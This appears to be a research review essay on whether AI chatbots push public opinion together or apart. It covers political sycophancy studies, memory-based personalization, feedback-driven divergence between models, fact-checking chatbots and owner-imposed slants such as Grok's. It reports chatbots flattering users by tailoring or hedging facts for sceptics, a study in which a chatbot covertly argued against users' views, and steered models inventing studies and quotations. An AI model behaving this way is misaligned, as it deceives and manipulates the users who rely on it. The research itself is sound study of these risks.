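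Giving everyone the same answer shrinks the gap between any two users' opinions by a fixed fraction, as in Thejaswi and colleagues' equation for writing style. Here the fraction is a fifth. Suppose two users stand at 2 and 8 on a ten-point scale. If the chatbot answers 5 to both, they move to 2.6 and 7.4, and the gap shrinks from 6 to 4.8. It would shrink just as much if the chatbot answered 0 to both or 10 to both, so convergence doesn't depend on the chatbot being moderate or accurate. If the chatbot instead matches each user's opinion, the gap stays at 6. If it flatters them by answering 0 to the first and 10 to the second, they move to 1.6 and 8.4, and the gap grows to 6.8.

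The size of the convergence thus comes mostly from an assumption. The conversations could show whether users with different opinions got different answers, but simulated users are a doubtful guide to that because real people reveal their politics in less predictable ways. Rosen-Birch objects that Burn-Murdoch ignored sycophancy. The 20% weight is also hard to defend. Burn-Murdoch took it from research on persuasion, but according to Rosen-Birch, that research tested models instructed to persuade people and does not support a 20% shift in every conversation.

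Burn-Murdoch's conclusion also equates moderate views with expert views, but the two differ widely on some questions. If half the public thinks a vaccine is safe and half thinks it is deadly, the moderate position is that it is somewhat dangerous, and possibly no expert holds that view.

### What happens when the consensus is wrong?

Network news shows that a medium that draws people toward the same views can also weaken dissent. The networks relied on officials and accredited experts for their stories. Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026), which is broadly hopeful about chatbots, acknowledges that this system produced wide agreement on basic facts but also helped the US government fight a war based on lies.

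Matthews describes how Howard K. Smith, a CBS reporter, spoke up in 1961 for the Freedom Riders, activists who rode buses through the South to challenge racial segregation. The head of CBS, William Paley, fired Smith for "editorializing". A few years later a reporter could say the same things on air without trouble, because public opinion had changed. Television followed that change more than it led it. The civil rights movement had other ways to reach people, including churches, marches and its own newspapers.

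A public that relied on chatbots would need similar outlets. A new argument reaches a model only if somebody publishes it where the model's developer or search tool will find it, and even then older and more numerous texts may outweigh it. Once a correction gets through, a converging medium has the advantage of reaching many people at once. When the CBS newsreader Walter Cronkite turned against the Vietnam War in 1968, his judgement mattered because so much of the country was watching. Matthews stresses that such moments were rare.

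Unlike a television viewer in 1965, a chatbot user can ask for the other side of a story and get it in seconds, but only if they suspect there is one. Private chatbot answers also don't create the common knowledge that television did, when viewers knew their neighbours had seen the same newscast. Grok's public replies on X are an exception.

Experts can establish whether a vaccine works, but they have no special authority on many political questions, such as how much freedom to give up for equality. In a test described in The Argument, the journalist Kelsey Piper asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 the same 15 questions in several languages. The models tended to express liberal, secular values even in languages whose speakers typically don't share them. When models give the same answer to a question of values, they spread a preference, and readers may take it for a fact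 because the same models also give them facts.

The models' shared preferences can also be inconsistent. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo tested this with policy dilemmas, in a study described in ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026). In one, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1%. The chatbot advised against the pause, but when the question described it as an existing policy and asked whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advised keeping it.

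The researchers wrote 24 such scenarios about animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality. They varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100% and described each version once as a new plan and once as an existing one. They gave each of six chatbots the resulting 4,800 prompts. The chatbots favoured the plan about 70% of the time when it already existed and about 34% of the time when it was new, so their advice must have changed in at least 36% of the matched pairs, although only the description differed. Two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern.

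Some caution about change is reasonable, because a new rule costs money to introduce and an existing one has already been tried. People also favor the status quo. *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023) reports an experiment in which a large, nationally representative sample judged the layout of a town designed for walking and cycling. People who read that the layout was only planned rated it lower than those who read that it already existed. The chatbots may have learned this preference from human writing.

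Wynes and colleagues found no strong sign of this bias in recipes or in advice on home heating. In policy advice, however, it could slow the discovery of better policies. Chatbots would tell a government that already had the turbine rule to keep it and a government without the rule not to adopt it, so neither would find out how the alternative worked. Asking a second chatbot would seldom expose the problem, because only 6.2% of the variation in the advice depended on which chatbot gave it. An official would do better to ask the same chatbot twice, once saying the policy is in place and once saying it isn't.

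## Does the same chatbot tell different users different things?

The hope that chatbots will bring opinions closer together depends on chatbots giving different people much the same answers. But if a chatbot's advice changes when a question describes a policy as old instead of new, it might also change depending on who is asking.

A chatbot can learn about a user from what they say about themselves, from hints in their opinions or wording, or from stored notes. Even if it starts with none of this information, its replies can drift toward the user's view as the conversation goes on.

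How the model uses the information depends largely on its post-training. As Timoneda (2026) explains in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, graders tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so models learn to be sycophantic. This training makes replies more alike when the same reply pleases everyone, as a favourable book review might, but makes them differ more when users want to hear opposite things.

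A chatbot that adjusts only its tone or examples for each user still gives everyone the same facts. The risk to collective knowledge grows when it changes what it emphasizes, how confident it sounds or which sources it recommends, and is greatest when it changes its factual claims.

### How far do answers follow a user's politics?

*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested what happens when users state their politics. It asked six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 500 survey questions that divide Democrats from Republicans, and checked whether each model's answers were closer to those of Democrats or Republicans. With no information about the user, the models were closer to Democrats on 70% to 77% of the questions. When the request began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", that share fell to between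 14% and 43%. Introducing the user as a progressive Democrat raised it less, to between 85% and 93%.

The imbalance may be a ceiling effect, since answers that already resemble Democrats' have little room to move further left. The models also seem to treat an anonymous questioner as a liberal. When the researchers asked which answer the unidentified person wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time, so answers to anonymous users may be tailored too. Brazilian researchers have also found that models tend to mirror a user's politics once told what they are, according to La Banca, writing for the news agency Agência FAPESP.

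These were mostly questions of opinion, and people who hear different opinions can still share the same facts. Timoneda tested questions of both opinion and fact in 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems. The simulated users didn't name a party. They gave their views on a topic over several messages, asked the chatbot a direct question about it, and pressed twice for a clear answer. Two AI judges scored the answers from 0 to 10. The table shows how much GPT-5.5's average scores differed between users with opposing views.

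| Topic | Users compared | Difference in GPT-5.5's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pineapple on pizza | Against and in favour | 5.1 points |
| Legal abortion | Strongly conservative and strongly liberal | 3.6 points |
| Climate change | Strongly sceptical and strongly convinced | 0.02 points |
| Nazism | Sympathetic and neutral | 0 points |

GPT-5.5 adapted its answers to users' views most on a matter of taste, and hardly at all on questions settled by strong evidence or near-universal moral agreement. Most of the other systems also barely changed their answers on climate change, and all of them condemned Nazism to every user. The main exception was Grok 4.3, whose answers on climate change scored 9.6 for agreement with the scientific consensus when it had no information about the user, but 6.8 when the user was strongly sceptical. In about a quarter of its answers to sceptics, it sided with them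 outright.

When Google's Gemma 4 gave an answer, it matched the consensus, but nearly half of its replies to sceptics took no position. The people who most need a correction therefore often don't get one, and they have no way of knowing that other users got a clear answer.

Since these users had already given their opinion on the topic, a chatbot could agree with them without inferring anything about their wider politics. The abortion conversations tested inference better because they ended with a question about gun control, which the users hadn't mentioned. Every system could place the users correctly on a scale from conservative to liberal, but only Grok's answers on guns shifted with their politics, so a model that can guess a user's ideology won't necessarily apply the guess to a new subject.

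Replies can also change before the user asks a direct question. The gap between DeepSeek's replies to strongly liberal and strongly conservative users grew from about 1.4 points after the first statement about abortion to 4 points after the fourth. The statements became more forceful as the script went on, which may explain the growing gap better than the length of the conversation does. Timoneda cites other research in which sustained argument produced two to three times as much sycophancy as a direct question.

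### Do liberals and conservatives get different facts?

For *AI Pandering* (2026), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues had AI systems argue about politics. A DeepSeek model played five characters, ranging from a right-wing populist to an anti-establishment progressive, in a confrontational, curious or sympathetic tone. Each character argued with ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, and with Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety, without naming its ideology. The researchers ran each combination of character and tone 100 times.

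The chatbots moved toward the simulated user's opening view in 60% to 90% of conversations. This is less alarming than it sounds, partly because the result depended on the simulated user's judgement. The researchers told it to end the conversation with a code word once it had convinced the chatbot. Some simulated users also held compatible views, so a chatbot could agree with each of them without contradicting itself. For example, the mainstream conservative believed that elections should be secure and trusted by both parties, while the mainstream liberal believed that US elections are overwhelmingly secure.

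After the arguments, the researchers asked the chatbots the same factual questions, regardless of which character they had been talking to. Asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election, ChatGPT gave an explicit "no" in more than 85% of its replies to centrist and liberal characters, but in only 60% to 70% of its replies to the right-wing populist. In the other replies it typically hedged, for instance by acknowledging "concerns" before adding that investigations had found no evidence. Its answers on the main cause of global warming and on whether vaccines do more harm than good showed no political pattern.

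ChatGPT therefore seldom gave the characters opposite answers, but it stated one fact less firmly to those likely to doubt it. The chatbots' numerical ratings of their confidence in facts also varied with the user's politics. Such small differences could matter in a public dispute, because one person could quote ChatGPT's statement that illegal immigrants did not vote in large numbers, while another could quote its hedged answer as a sign that the question is still open.

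Both chatbots also recommended different news sources to different characters. This could do more lasting damage than a hedged answer, because two people who look up a disputed fact in outlets that share their politics may find new reasons to disagree.

The chatbots tailored other recommendations too. Grok suggested Naomi Klein's books almost only to the progressive activist and Ann Coulter's almost only to conservatives. About two-thirds of ChatGPT's recommendations of George Orwell went to the right-wing populist. ChatGPT also recommended health-food restaurants to the progressive about three times as often as to other characters, which stereotypes the user but doesn't harm public knowledge.

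### Would real users get the same treatment?

Simulated users let researchers vary a person's politics while keeping the rest of the instructions the same, and repeat the conversation many times. Here, the simulated users kept their original position in more than 85% of conversations in most conditions, so any apparent agreement probably didn't come from them giving way.

The simulated characters differ from real users in ways that probably exaggerate the effect. Bisbee and colleagues acknowledge that their characters expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most people do, and describe the results as an upper limit. The characters were also trying to win an argument, whereas many people ask one question and leave. A simulation can't show how often people have such conversations or what they believe afterwards.

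The researchers checked this against WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They compiled 60 pairs of politically loaded terms, such as "illegal immigrant" and "undocumented worker", and used them to score the wording in 7,674 political conversations from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative). They excluded conversations in which the user had asked for a particular political perspective. Even after they adjusted for topic, ChatGPT's wording was 0.32 points more conservative for each point more conservative the user's was. Users at opposite ends of the scale would get replies about 0.64 points apart.

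The effect was somewhat stronger, at 0.42 points, when the researchers compared conversations by the same person. This suggests that ChatGPT was responding more to the words in the current conversation than to information kept about the user from earlier ones.

The check confirms that ChatGPT mirrors real people's vocabulary, but not that it gives them different facts. Someone answering a question about "illegal immigrants" may repeat the phrase simply because it was in the question. The conversations also came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Bisbee and colleagues found only 39 users who called themselves liberal and three who called themselves conservative.

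### What does a chatbot's memory add?

A chatbot that remembers its users can tailor an answer even when the question contains no clue to their politics. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested this with ChatGPT accounts. They gave one account opinions on abortion, gun rights, vaccination and diversity programmes that are typical of Republican voters, and gave another account opinions typical of Democrats. ChatGPT saved nothing to memory when they repeated the statements up to ten times, and it recorded support for abortion rights only after eight messages of discussion.

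The researchers then started new chats and asked eight questions on other subjects. The words "economy" and "local" appeared more often in answers to the Republican account, and "democracy" and "global" in answers to the Democratic one. Entering the opinions as standing instructions had similar effects. Answers to a neutral user were most like those to a Democrat with such instructions, which fits Törnberg and Schimmel's finding about anonymous questioners. But with so few accounts and questions, the effect of memory is hard to separate from the chance variation in any chatbot's replies.

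*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), reports preliminary results from a larger test with real users that separated personalization from chance variation. Just before the US midterm elections in November 2026, the centre recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension put the same political questions to each person's own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Comparing the two answers without memory showed how much ChatGPT's replies vary by chance. Two AI judges rated each answer from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans), without being told which answers were personalized.

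With memory on, answers moved toward the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on the judges' scale. If answers shifted this much for supporters of both parties and the ratings follow bell curves, the answer given to a Republican would be more favourable to Republicans than the answer given to a Democrat on the same question about 56% of the time. If memory made no difference, the figure would be 50%. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasized, and CITP found no substantial differences in tone or in the sources used.

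The effect is far smaller than the one Törnberg and Schimmel produced with a single sentence. Real accounts contain recipes, emails and homework as well as political opinions, and few people tell a chatbot which party they support. CITP's test may understate total tailoring because it gave every participant the same questions, while in ordinary use a Republican and a Democrat would also word their questions differently. Even with memory off, ChatGPT often has access to a user's name and approximate location.

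### Does personalization change what people believe?

The evidence is mixed on whether personalization makes a chatbot more persuasive. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a study of political persuasion by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), who adapted a chatbot's arguments to people's demographic details or initial opinions. This had only a small effect on persuasion compared with changing the model's size, its post-training or the rhetorical strategy in its instructions. Matz and colleagues (2024), however, found that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles were more influential than generic ones.

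Hackenburg and colleagues' result is reassuring about propaganda, because a campaign that wants to change a voter's mind gains little from knowing the voter's age and opinions. It is less reassuring about fragmentation, because a person can lose the facts they share with others without changing their own mind. This would happen if their chatbot kept confirming what they already believe while the people around them gradually accepted a correction.

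Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the effects of personalization over a longer period. In their trial, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a questionnaire, and a third's had no personal information.

As the days went by, all three groups felt closer to the chatbot and rated it as more competent and useful. Personalization made no significant difference to any of this, although participants noticed when the chatbot used personal information. Personalization also didn't make them accept more of the chatbot's impossible suggestions for using a household object. Repeated use seems to have mattered more than personalization, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so familiarity with the daily questionnaires could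 also have changed people's ratings.

In the trial, people with personalized chatbots were less willing to take their advice on the first day, perhaps because the familiarity felt presumptuous, though the gap later narrowed. The rate at which people revealed personal information also grew faster when their chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Outside the laboratory, this would give a company more information for tailoring its chatbot's answers. The trial provides little evidence about political belief, because it concerned relationship advice and the chatbots had instructions to use what participants had told them but not to speculate about anything else.

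A field experiment suggests that political messages change opinions only slowly when they come up in ordinary chatbot use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot argued against users' views on universal basic income whenever the conversation allowed. After eight weeks, their attitudes had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 51st. The chatbot used a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 when it discussed the subject openly. The experiment can't show how firmly a chatbot that flatters its users would entrench their views, because such a chatbot pushes them toward what they already think.

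### Could everyone end up with a private reality?

People had similar fears about earlier technology. In 2001 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein warned that the internet would let people retreat into "echo chambers" of like-minded people. A decade later the activist Eli Pariser popularized the term "filter bubble" for the narrow view people get when algorithms choose what each person sees.

The effects researchers measured were often smaller than feared. A 2015 study by researchers at Facebook found that users' own choices limited their exposure to opposing news more than the site's ranking algorithm did. Around the 2020 US election, another team gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months. This changed what those users saw but had no detectable effect on how polarized they were.

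Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024) found that all five chatbots they tested tended to agree with opinionated statements, and they applied the older term "echo chamber" to chatbots in *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*. Chatbots could go further than social media because, as Timoneda points out, a feed selects from existing material, whereas a chatbot composes a new answer for each user. Two people with different feeds can at least send each other the articles they have read, but a private answer has no other readers who might object to it.

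The strongest forecasts extend this to everything a person reads or watches. In *Filter Babel*, Sarkar (2026) imagines a woman, Maya, who loves a novelist. Nobody else has heard of him because an AI invented him for her. When her colleague mentions a documentary about Everest, she can't tell whether she has seen the same one. Sarkar quotes Bergstrom and Ogbunu, who call such a life a "private Truman show" and warn that people without a shared understanding of the world could not make good decisions together.

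Sarkar adds that words could lose their common meanings, since people learn what words refer to partly from shared experiences. AI translators might hide the problem by rewording every message for its recipient, so people could keep talking without noticing they no longer understood each other. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* suggests that a chatbot's memory and warmth could also change how people form beliefs, by making them give more weight to what it tells them. The paper treats the rare cases in which chatbots have fed users' delusions as the visible extreme of a wider shift, but presents this as an idea that needs research.

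For these forecasts to come true, chatbots would have to recognize differences between users and then give them conflicting accounts of the world. The experiments suggest that chatbots do recognize these differences. They also suggest that chatbots give different users conflicting answers on contested opinions, but only in limited cases on settled facts. People would also have to replace shared sources with private ones, which has not happened for news, where only 1% of people call AI their main source. Sarkar notes that wars, pandemics and economic shocks would still affect everyone, though people might interpret them through very different stories.

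Personalization could also work against fragmentation instead of reinforcing what each user already believes. Sarkar describes an AI tutor that finds a user's blind spots, presents conflicting evidence and makes the user judge its sources. However, a company that both supplied people's information and taught them to evaluate it would have a conflict of interest.

The least tested condition is that tailored answers gradually move people's factual beliefs apart. CITP measured what ChatGPT wrote but not what its users came to believe, and the DeepMind trial followed people for five days but didn't measure their beliefs about public facts. Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning people to use a chatbot with memory on or off for several months, then asking both groups the same factual questions. If memory fragments knowledge, the answers of people with different politics should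 differ more in the group with memory on.

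## Could rival models drift into rival political camps?

People could also lose shared facts if conservatives used one company's chatbot and liberals used another's, even if each chatbot gave all its users the same answers. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could happen without any company planning it. Suppose chatbot A has slightly more Republican users than Democratic ones, and chatbot B has slightly more Democrats. Each company trains its next version on the answers its own users liked, so A's answers become a little more conservative and B's a little more liberal. Some users then switch to the chatbot that now suits them better, which makes the next round of feedback more one-sided.

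Törnberg and colleagues call this loop the "centrifugal alignment spiral". For it to work, people's politics must affect which model they choose, feedback from different audiences must make models answer differently, and users must notice the differences and act on them.

The Financial Times analysis, which found that chatbots pull users toward moderate, expert views, accounted for people choosing chatbots by their politics. According to Hvylya's *Grok Nudges Right, GPT Nudges Left*, the analysis matched simulated users to chatbots using polling on which chatbots each party's supporters prefer. But it treated the chatbots as fixed, so it can't show what would happen if they learned from those users.

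### Do people choose chatbots by their politics?

Heseltine, Bail and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 1,884 Americans. Participants judged answers from four AI systems and later chose one of the systems for a task that paid them for accuracy. The experiment varied whether participants saw the systems' brand names or neutral labels, and whether they saw political or general knowledge questions first.

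Törnberg and colleagues report that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties' choices was 10.3 percentage points at first and 19.9 points in the later, paid task. Offering money for accurate answers didn't stop people from choosing along party lines. But the money may not be what widened the gap, because by then participants had also seen more of the systems' answers.

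A 20-point gap between the parties in chatbot choice would not divide them into separate camps. If 60% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats choose the same one of two chatbots, and the parties are equally large, 40% of that chatbot's users are Democrats.

Participants also tended to stick with a system. About 71% returned to one they had preferred earlier, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen at random. Törnberg and colleagues' figures for each group imply that about 77% returned when they could see brand names and 65% when they couldn't. Brand loyalty can explain only part of this, and some participants may have thought that one system gave better answers.

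### Can feedback pull two copies of a model apart?

To test the effect of feedback, Törnberg and colleagues trained pairs of identical models on the preferences of simulated users. They took 500 Pew survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. For each question, the model wrote eight answers, and each simulated user picked a favourite and a least favourite. Simulated Democrats and Republicans favoured whichever answer was most popular among real members of their own party. One model in each pair learned from an audience that was 90% Democratic, and the other from one that was 90% Republican.

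The researchers then asked both copies 160 new questions that also divide the parties. Averaged over five training runs per model, the two copies of Mistral 7B chose different answers to 12.1% of the questions, compared with 20.6% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and 40.9% for Qwen2.5 1.5B. In all 15 runs, the copy with the Democratic audience chose answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats than the other copy's answers.

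These percentages overstate the political difference. Törnberg and colleagues scored each answer by the share of Democrats who chose it in the survey minus the share of Republicans who did. In one set of runs, the results imply that the two copies' average scores differed by only about 2 to 5 percentage points. Many individual answers changed in ways that didn't match the audience's politics. The study also had no pairs trained separately on the same audience's feedback, which would have shown how often two copies differ by chance. With gentler training, the Qwen and Mistral copies differed on fewer than 4% of questions.

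The effect sometimes spread to subjects the feedback hadn't covered. When the researchers removed all questions on one broad area, such as foreign policy, from the feedback and then tested the models on that area, the Qwen copies still differed on 34% to 40% of questions, and the difference kept most of its political direction. Mistral showed a stable political difference mainly on economics and welfare, and GPT-OSS's results were inconsistent. A company that gives a model one-sided feedback about taxes may therefore also change its answers on other subjects, though the models in this study didn't acquire a coherent ideology.

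In a smaller test with Qwen2.5 0.5B, the researchers tried a possible remedy they call *pooling*, which replaces some of each audience's feedback with feedback from the whole population.

| Share of feedback from the whole population | Questions on which the copies differed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

With full pooling, both copies learned from the same population, so the remaining 3.8% difference is a rough estimate of how much they differ by chance. The researchers ran each condition only once, on a very small model. In a companion test, increasing the number of simulated users per question from 10 to 50 raised the difference from 20.6% to 32.9%, although the audiences' opinions stayed the same. A model that keeps learning from one-sided feedback could therefore drift even if its users don't become more extreme.

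A company can pool its own users' feedback fairly easily, but that would do little if Republicans used one company's models and Democrats another's. The rivals would then have to learn from some common source, and companies guard their feedback data. Someone would also have to decide whose preferences count as the common standard. Averaging everyone's preferences could pull all models toward the majority's opinion, which would replace fragmentation with a monoculture.

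Pooling feedback from both parties could also produce a single model that answers Democrats and Republicans differently. Törnberg and colleagues trained single models on balanced feedback that stated each user's party. Mistral then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to 19% to 24% of new questions, while Qwen did so on only 3% to 4%. Such tailoring is a form of the sycophancy toward individuals that other researchers have measured directly.

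All these models are much smaller than the ones behind popular chatbots. Real users' feedback is also messier than the simulated kind, because people often disagree with their own party and mostly ask about things other than politics. The 90/10 split was a deliberate stress test, far more lopsided than the choices in the experiment with real people. The questions also concerned opinions, so the results don't show that feedback would make models disagree about facts, such as whether a vaccine is safe.

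### When would a small difference grow?

Törnberg and colleagues combined users' choices and models' learning in a simulation with 5,000 users and four models over 100 rounds. Every user has a fixed political position, x, between −1 (left) and 1 (right), and every model has a position, z, on the same scale. In each round, users choose among the models with

probability of choosing a model ∝ exp(−α × |x − z|),

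where α measures how much political fit matters to them. Each model then moves according to

new z = z + η × (its users' average feedback − z) − λ × z,

where users' feedback reflects their own positions, η is how strongly the model learns from it, and λ is how strongly the developer pulls the model back to the centre.

A simpler case shows when the models move apart. Suppose there are only two models, at −z and z, and half the users are at −0.4 and half at 0.4. When z is small, the users of the right-hand model have an average position of about 0.4αz. Putting this into the second formula shows that the model moves further right only if

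0.4α > 1 + λ/η.

In the main simulation, η is 0.05 and λ is 0.01, so α has to be greater than 3. The table shows what happens in the simpler case above and below that limit.

| How much political fit matters (α) | Models' positions at the start | Positions after 100 rounds | Share of each model's users from its own side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.05 and 0.05 | −0.007 and 0.007 | Falls from 55% to 51% |
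| 4 | −0.05 and 0.05 | −0.20 and 0.20 | Rises from 60% to 83% |

In Törnberg and colleagues' main simulation, which used α = 4, the models moved apart. Models that started slightly to the left or right almost always ended up on the side where they started. They hardly diverged when the researchers shuffled feedback among them or gave them all the same feedback. A stronger pull toward the centre also suppressed the divergence, while users' habit of returning to the same model strengthened it.

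The experiment with real people can't establish whether α is closer to 2 or 4. If participants saw a fairly clear political difference between the systems, the 19.9-point gap in their choices implies an α of about 2. If they saw half as much difference, they must have reacted to it more strongly, and α is about 4. The data are consistent with models drifting either apart or together. The strength of learning, η, is also uncertain. At 0.017, the lowest value from the training experiments, α would have to be nearly 4 for the models to drift apart.

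The simulation leaves out other reasons for choosing a chatbot, such as price, quality or an employer's contract. It also assumes that users reward a model for sharing their politics. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* describes a large survey of how Americans perceive AI's political answers. It reports that people in both parties did not seem to want an AI that flatters them and keeps them in an echo chamber. If users penalize obvious slant, their feedback could pull models back toward the centre.

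Törnberg and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the differences created by feedback would affect which model people choose. They suggest testing this by letting people choose between the Democratic- and Republican-trained copies without knowing which is which.

### Do people trust the other side's fact-checker?

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, came close to such a test with two fact-checking chatbots built from GPT-5.1. One could search only left-leaning news sites and was instructed to reflect left-leaning principles, and the other was its right-leaning counterpart. In one experiment, 293 Americans chose a chatbot after seeing examples of the news outlets each one used. The left-leaning chatbot attracted 88.8% of liberals and 75.4% of moderates, and the right-leaning one attracted 64.2% of conservatives. People therefore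 sort themselves when a label makes the slant obvious, but the experiment can't show whether they would notice a slant from the answers alone.

In another experiment, 412 people used both chatbots, and each chatbot changed their minds regardless of their politics. When a chatbot correctly confirmed a true headline, trust in the headline rose by an average of 0.93 points on a five-point scale. When it correctly rejected a false one, trust fell by 0.78 points. A chatbot from the other side was slightly less convincing when it confirmed a true headline that was awkward for the user's party, but no less convincing when it rejected a false headline.

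Sorting did little harm here because both chatbots were usually right. They gave correct verdicts on 80% to 91% of headlines, partly because both had instructions to consult fact-checking sites such as Snopes. But people also believed the chatbots' mistakes. When a chatbot wrongly rejected a true headline, trust fell by 0.96 points. If one side's chatbot were much less accurate, its users would probably adopt its errors.

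People on X already choose between chatbots when they want a claim checked. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) analysed all 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests that users sent to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two chatbots. Users who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity.

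On posts that both Grok and Perplexity rated, the two chatbots agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated a claim true and the other rated it false. In the remaining third, they differed more mildly. On a sample of 100 posts, human fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time, with Grok 54.5% of the time and with Perplexity 57.7% of the time. Much of the disagreement between the chatbots may therefore come from the difficulty of rating political claims. The comparison is rough, because the sample was small and the posts that people put to both chatbots may have been unusually contentious.

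Both Grok and the other chatbot were more likely to rate a post as inaccurate when it came from a Republican-leaning account, so Republicans who used Grok did not get a fact-checker that favored their side.

Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading the chatbots' fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But when participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, Republicans and Democrats responded to it differently, so a chatbot's reputation can divide people even when its answers don't. Perplexity's name had no such effect.

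The popularity of these chatbots may also weaken Community Notes, another way of correcting errors on X. Users write the notes, and X attaches a note to the original post if raters find it helpful. According to the news site Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found that fewer people wrote, rated or requested notes in the three months after Grok's arrival than expected from earlier trends. Renault and colleagues saw a similar decline but did not establish that Grok had caused it.

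### Can owners and governments impose a slant?

A company can also change its model's politics directly. In 2025 xAI added an instruction telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. Grok soon called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic insinuations. In Skeptical Science's *Consensus machines*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather explains that text labelled politically incorrect often contains racist and antisemitic views, so the instruction made Grok more likely to express those views too. xAI withdrew the instruction within days.

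Hausfather thinks the episode may suggest that owners can easily tamper with a model, but that the side effects could make it less useful and put off business customers. He expects the most powerful models to stay close to mainstream opinion while second-tier ones serve people who want slanted answers.

More precise methods can have side effects too. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a pattern of activity inside Llama 3.1 8B that distinguishes Republican from Democratic text. Strengthening the pattern in either direction while the model was writing changed its conclusions. When the model was pushed to the left, it completed a sentence about a $15 minimum wage by citing a study that showed gains for 41 million workers. When it was pushed to the right, it cited one that showed a cost of $1,200 per family. It also attributed quotations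 to real politicians, but Tam could not trace the quotations to them. A company that steered its model this way might spread invented evidence along with its opinions.

An owner can also build a slant into a reference work. Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia written by Grok and presented as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Posztos, 2026) compared the two encyclopedias' biographies of 1,614 American politicians in February and November 2026. For nine in ten Republicans, but only about half of the Democrats, Grokipedia's version read as if a more conservative author had written it. The most liberal politicians' biographies sounded more liberal than on Wikipedia. Grokipedia therefore exaggerates the differences between politicians more than it favours one party. Its influence could reach people who never use Grok, because other AI systems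 consult it.

China's government restricts all public chatbots in the country. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require them to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid output that incites people to subvert state power. The rules push Chinese chatbots toward the same answers on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, but they also separate Chinese users from people abroad who read other accounts. Chinese models still differ in other respects. PsyPost's *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* describes research that found ideological differences among Chinese models as well as among American ones. Developers elsewhere can also undo some of the restrictions in open-weight models. In February 2025 Perplexity released a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 retrained to answer questions on subjects China censors.

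In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that tells federal agencies to buy only language models that seek the truth and are ideologically neutral. In December the White House budget office told agencies how to put these requirements into contracts. The order doesn't forbid companies to sell the public slanted models, but a company might change its public model too, to avoid maintaining two versions.

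The models' overall political lean has not obviously changed. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed significantly as politics in Washington shifted. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) had 7,434 people judge models' answers to questions on contested issues. On average, liberals approved of every model's answers more than conservatives did, except Grok's.

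### Did Grok's slant last, and did users follow it?

Grok's political lean has varied from test to test. In Free Systems' survey, which covered models released by late summer 2025, Americans judged it the most left-wing of the major models. That November, PJ Media complained in *Grok Recommends Voting Democrat When Given Sample Ballots* (2025) that it had recommended a straight Democratic ticket in Virginia, though the evidence was a few users' screenshots. In a 2026 test described in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but its one-sided answers still leaned left more often than right. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* found that Grok leaned liberal on some issues and conservative on others.

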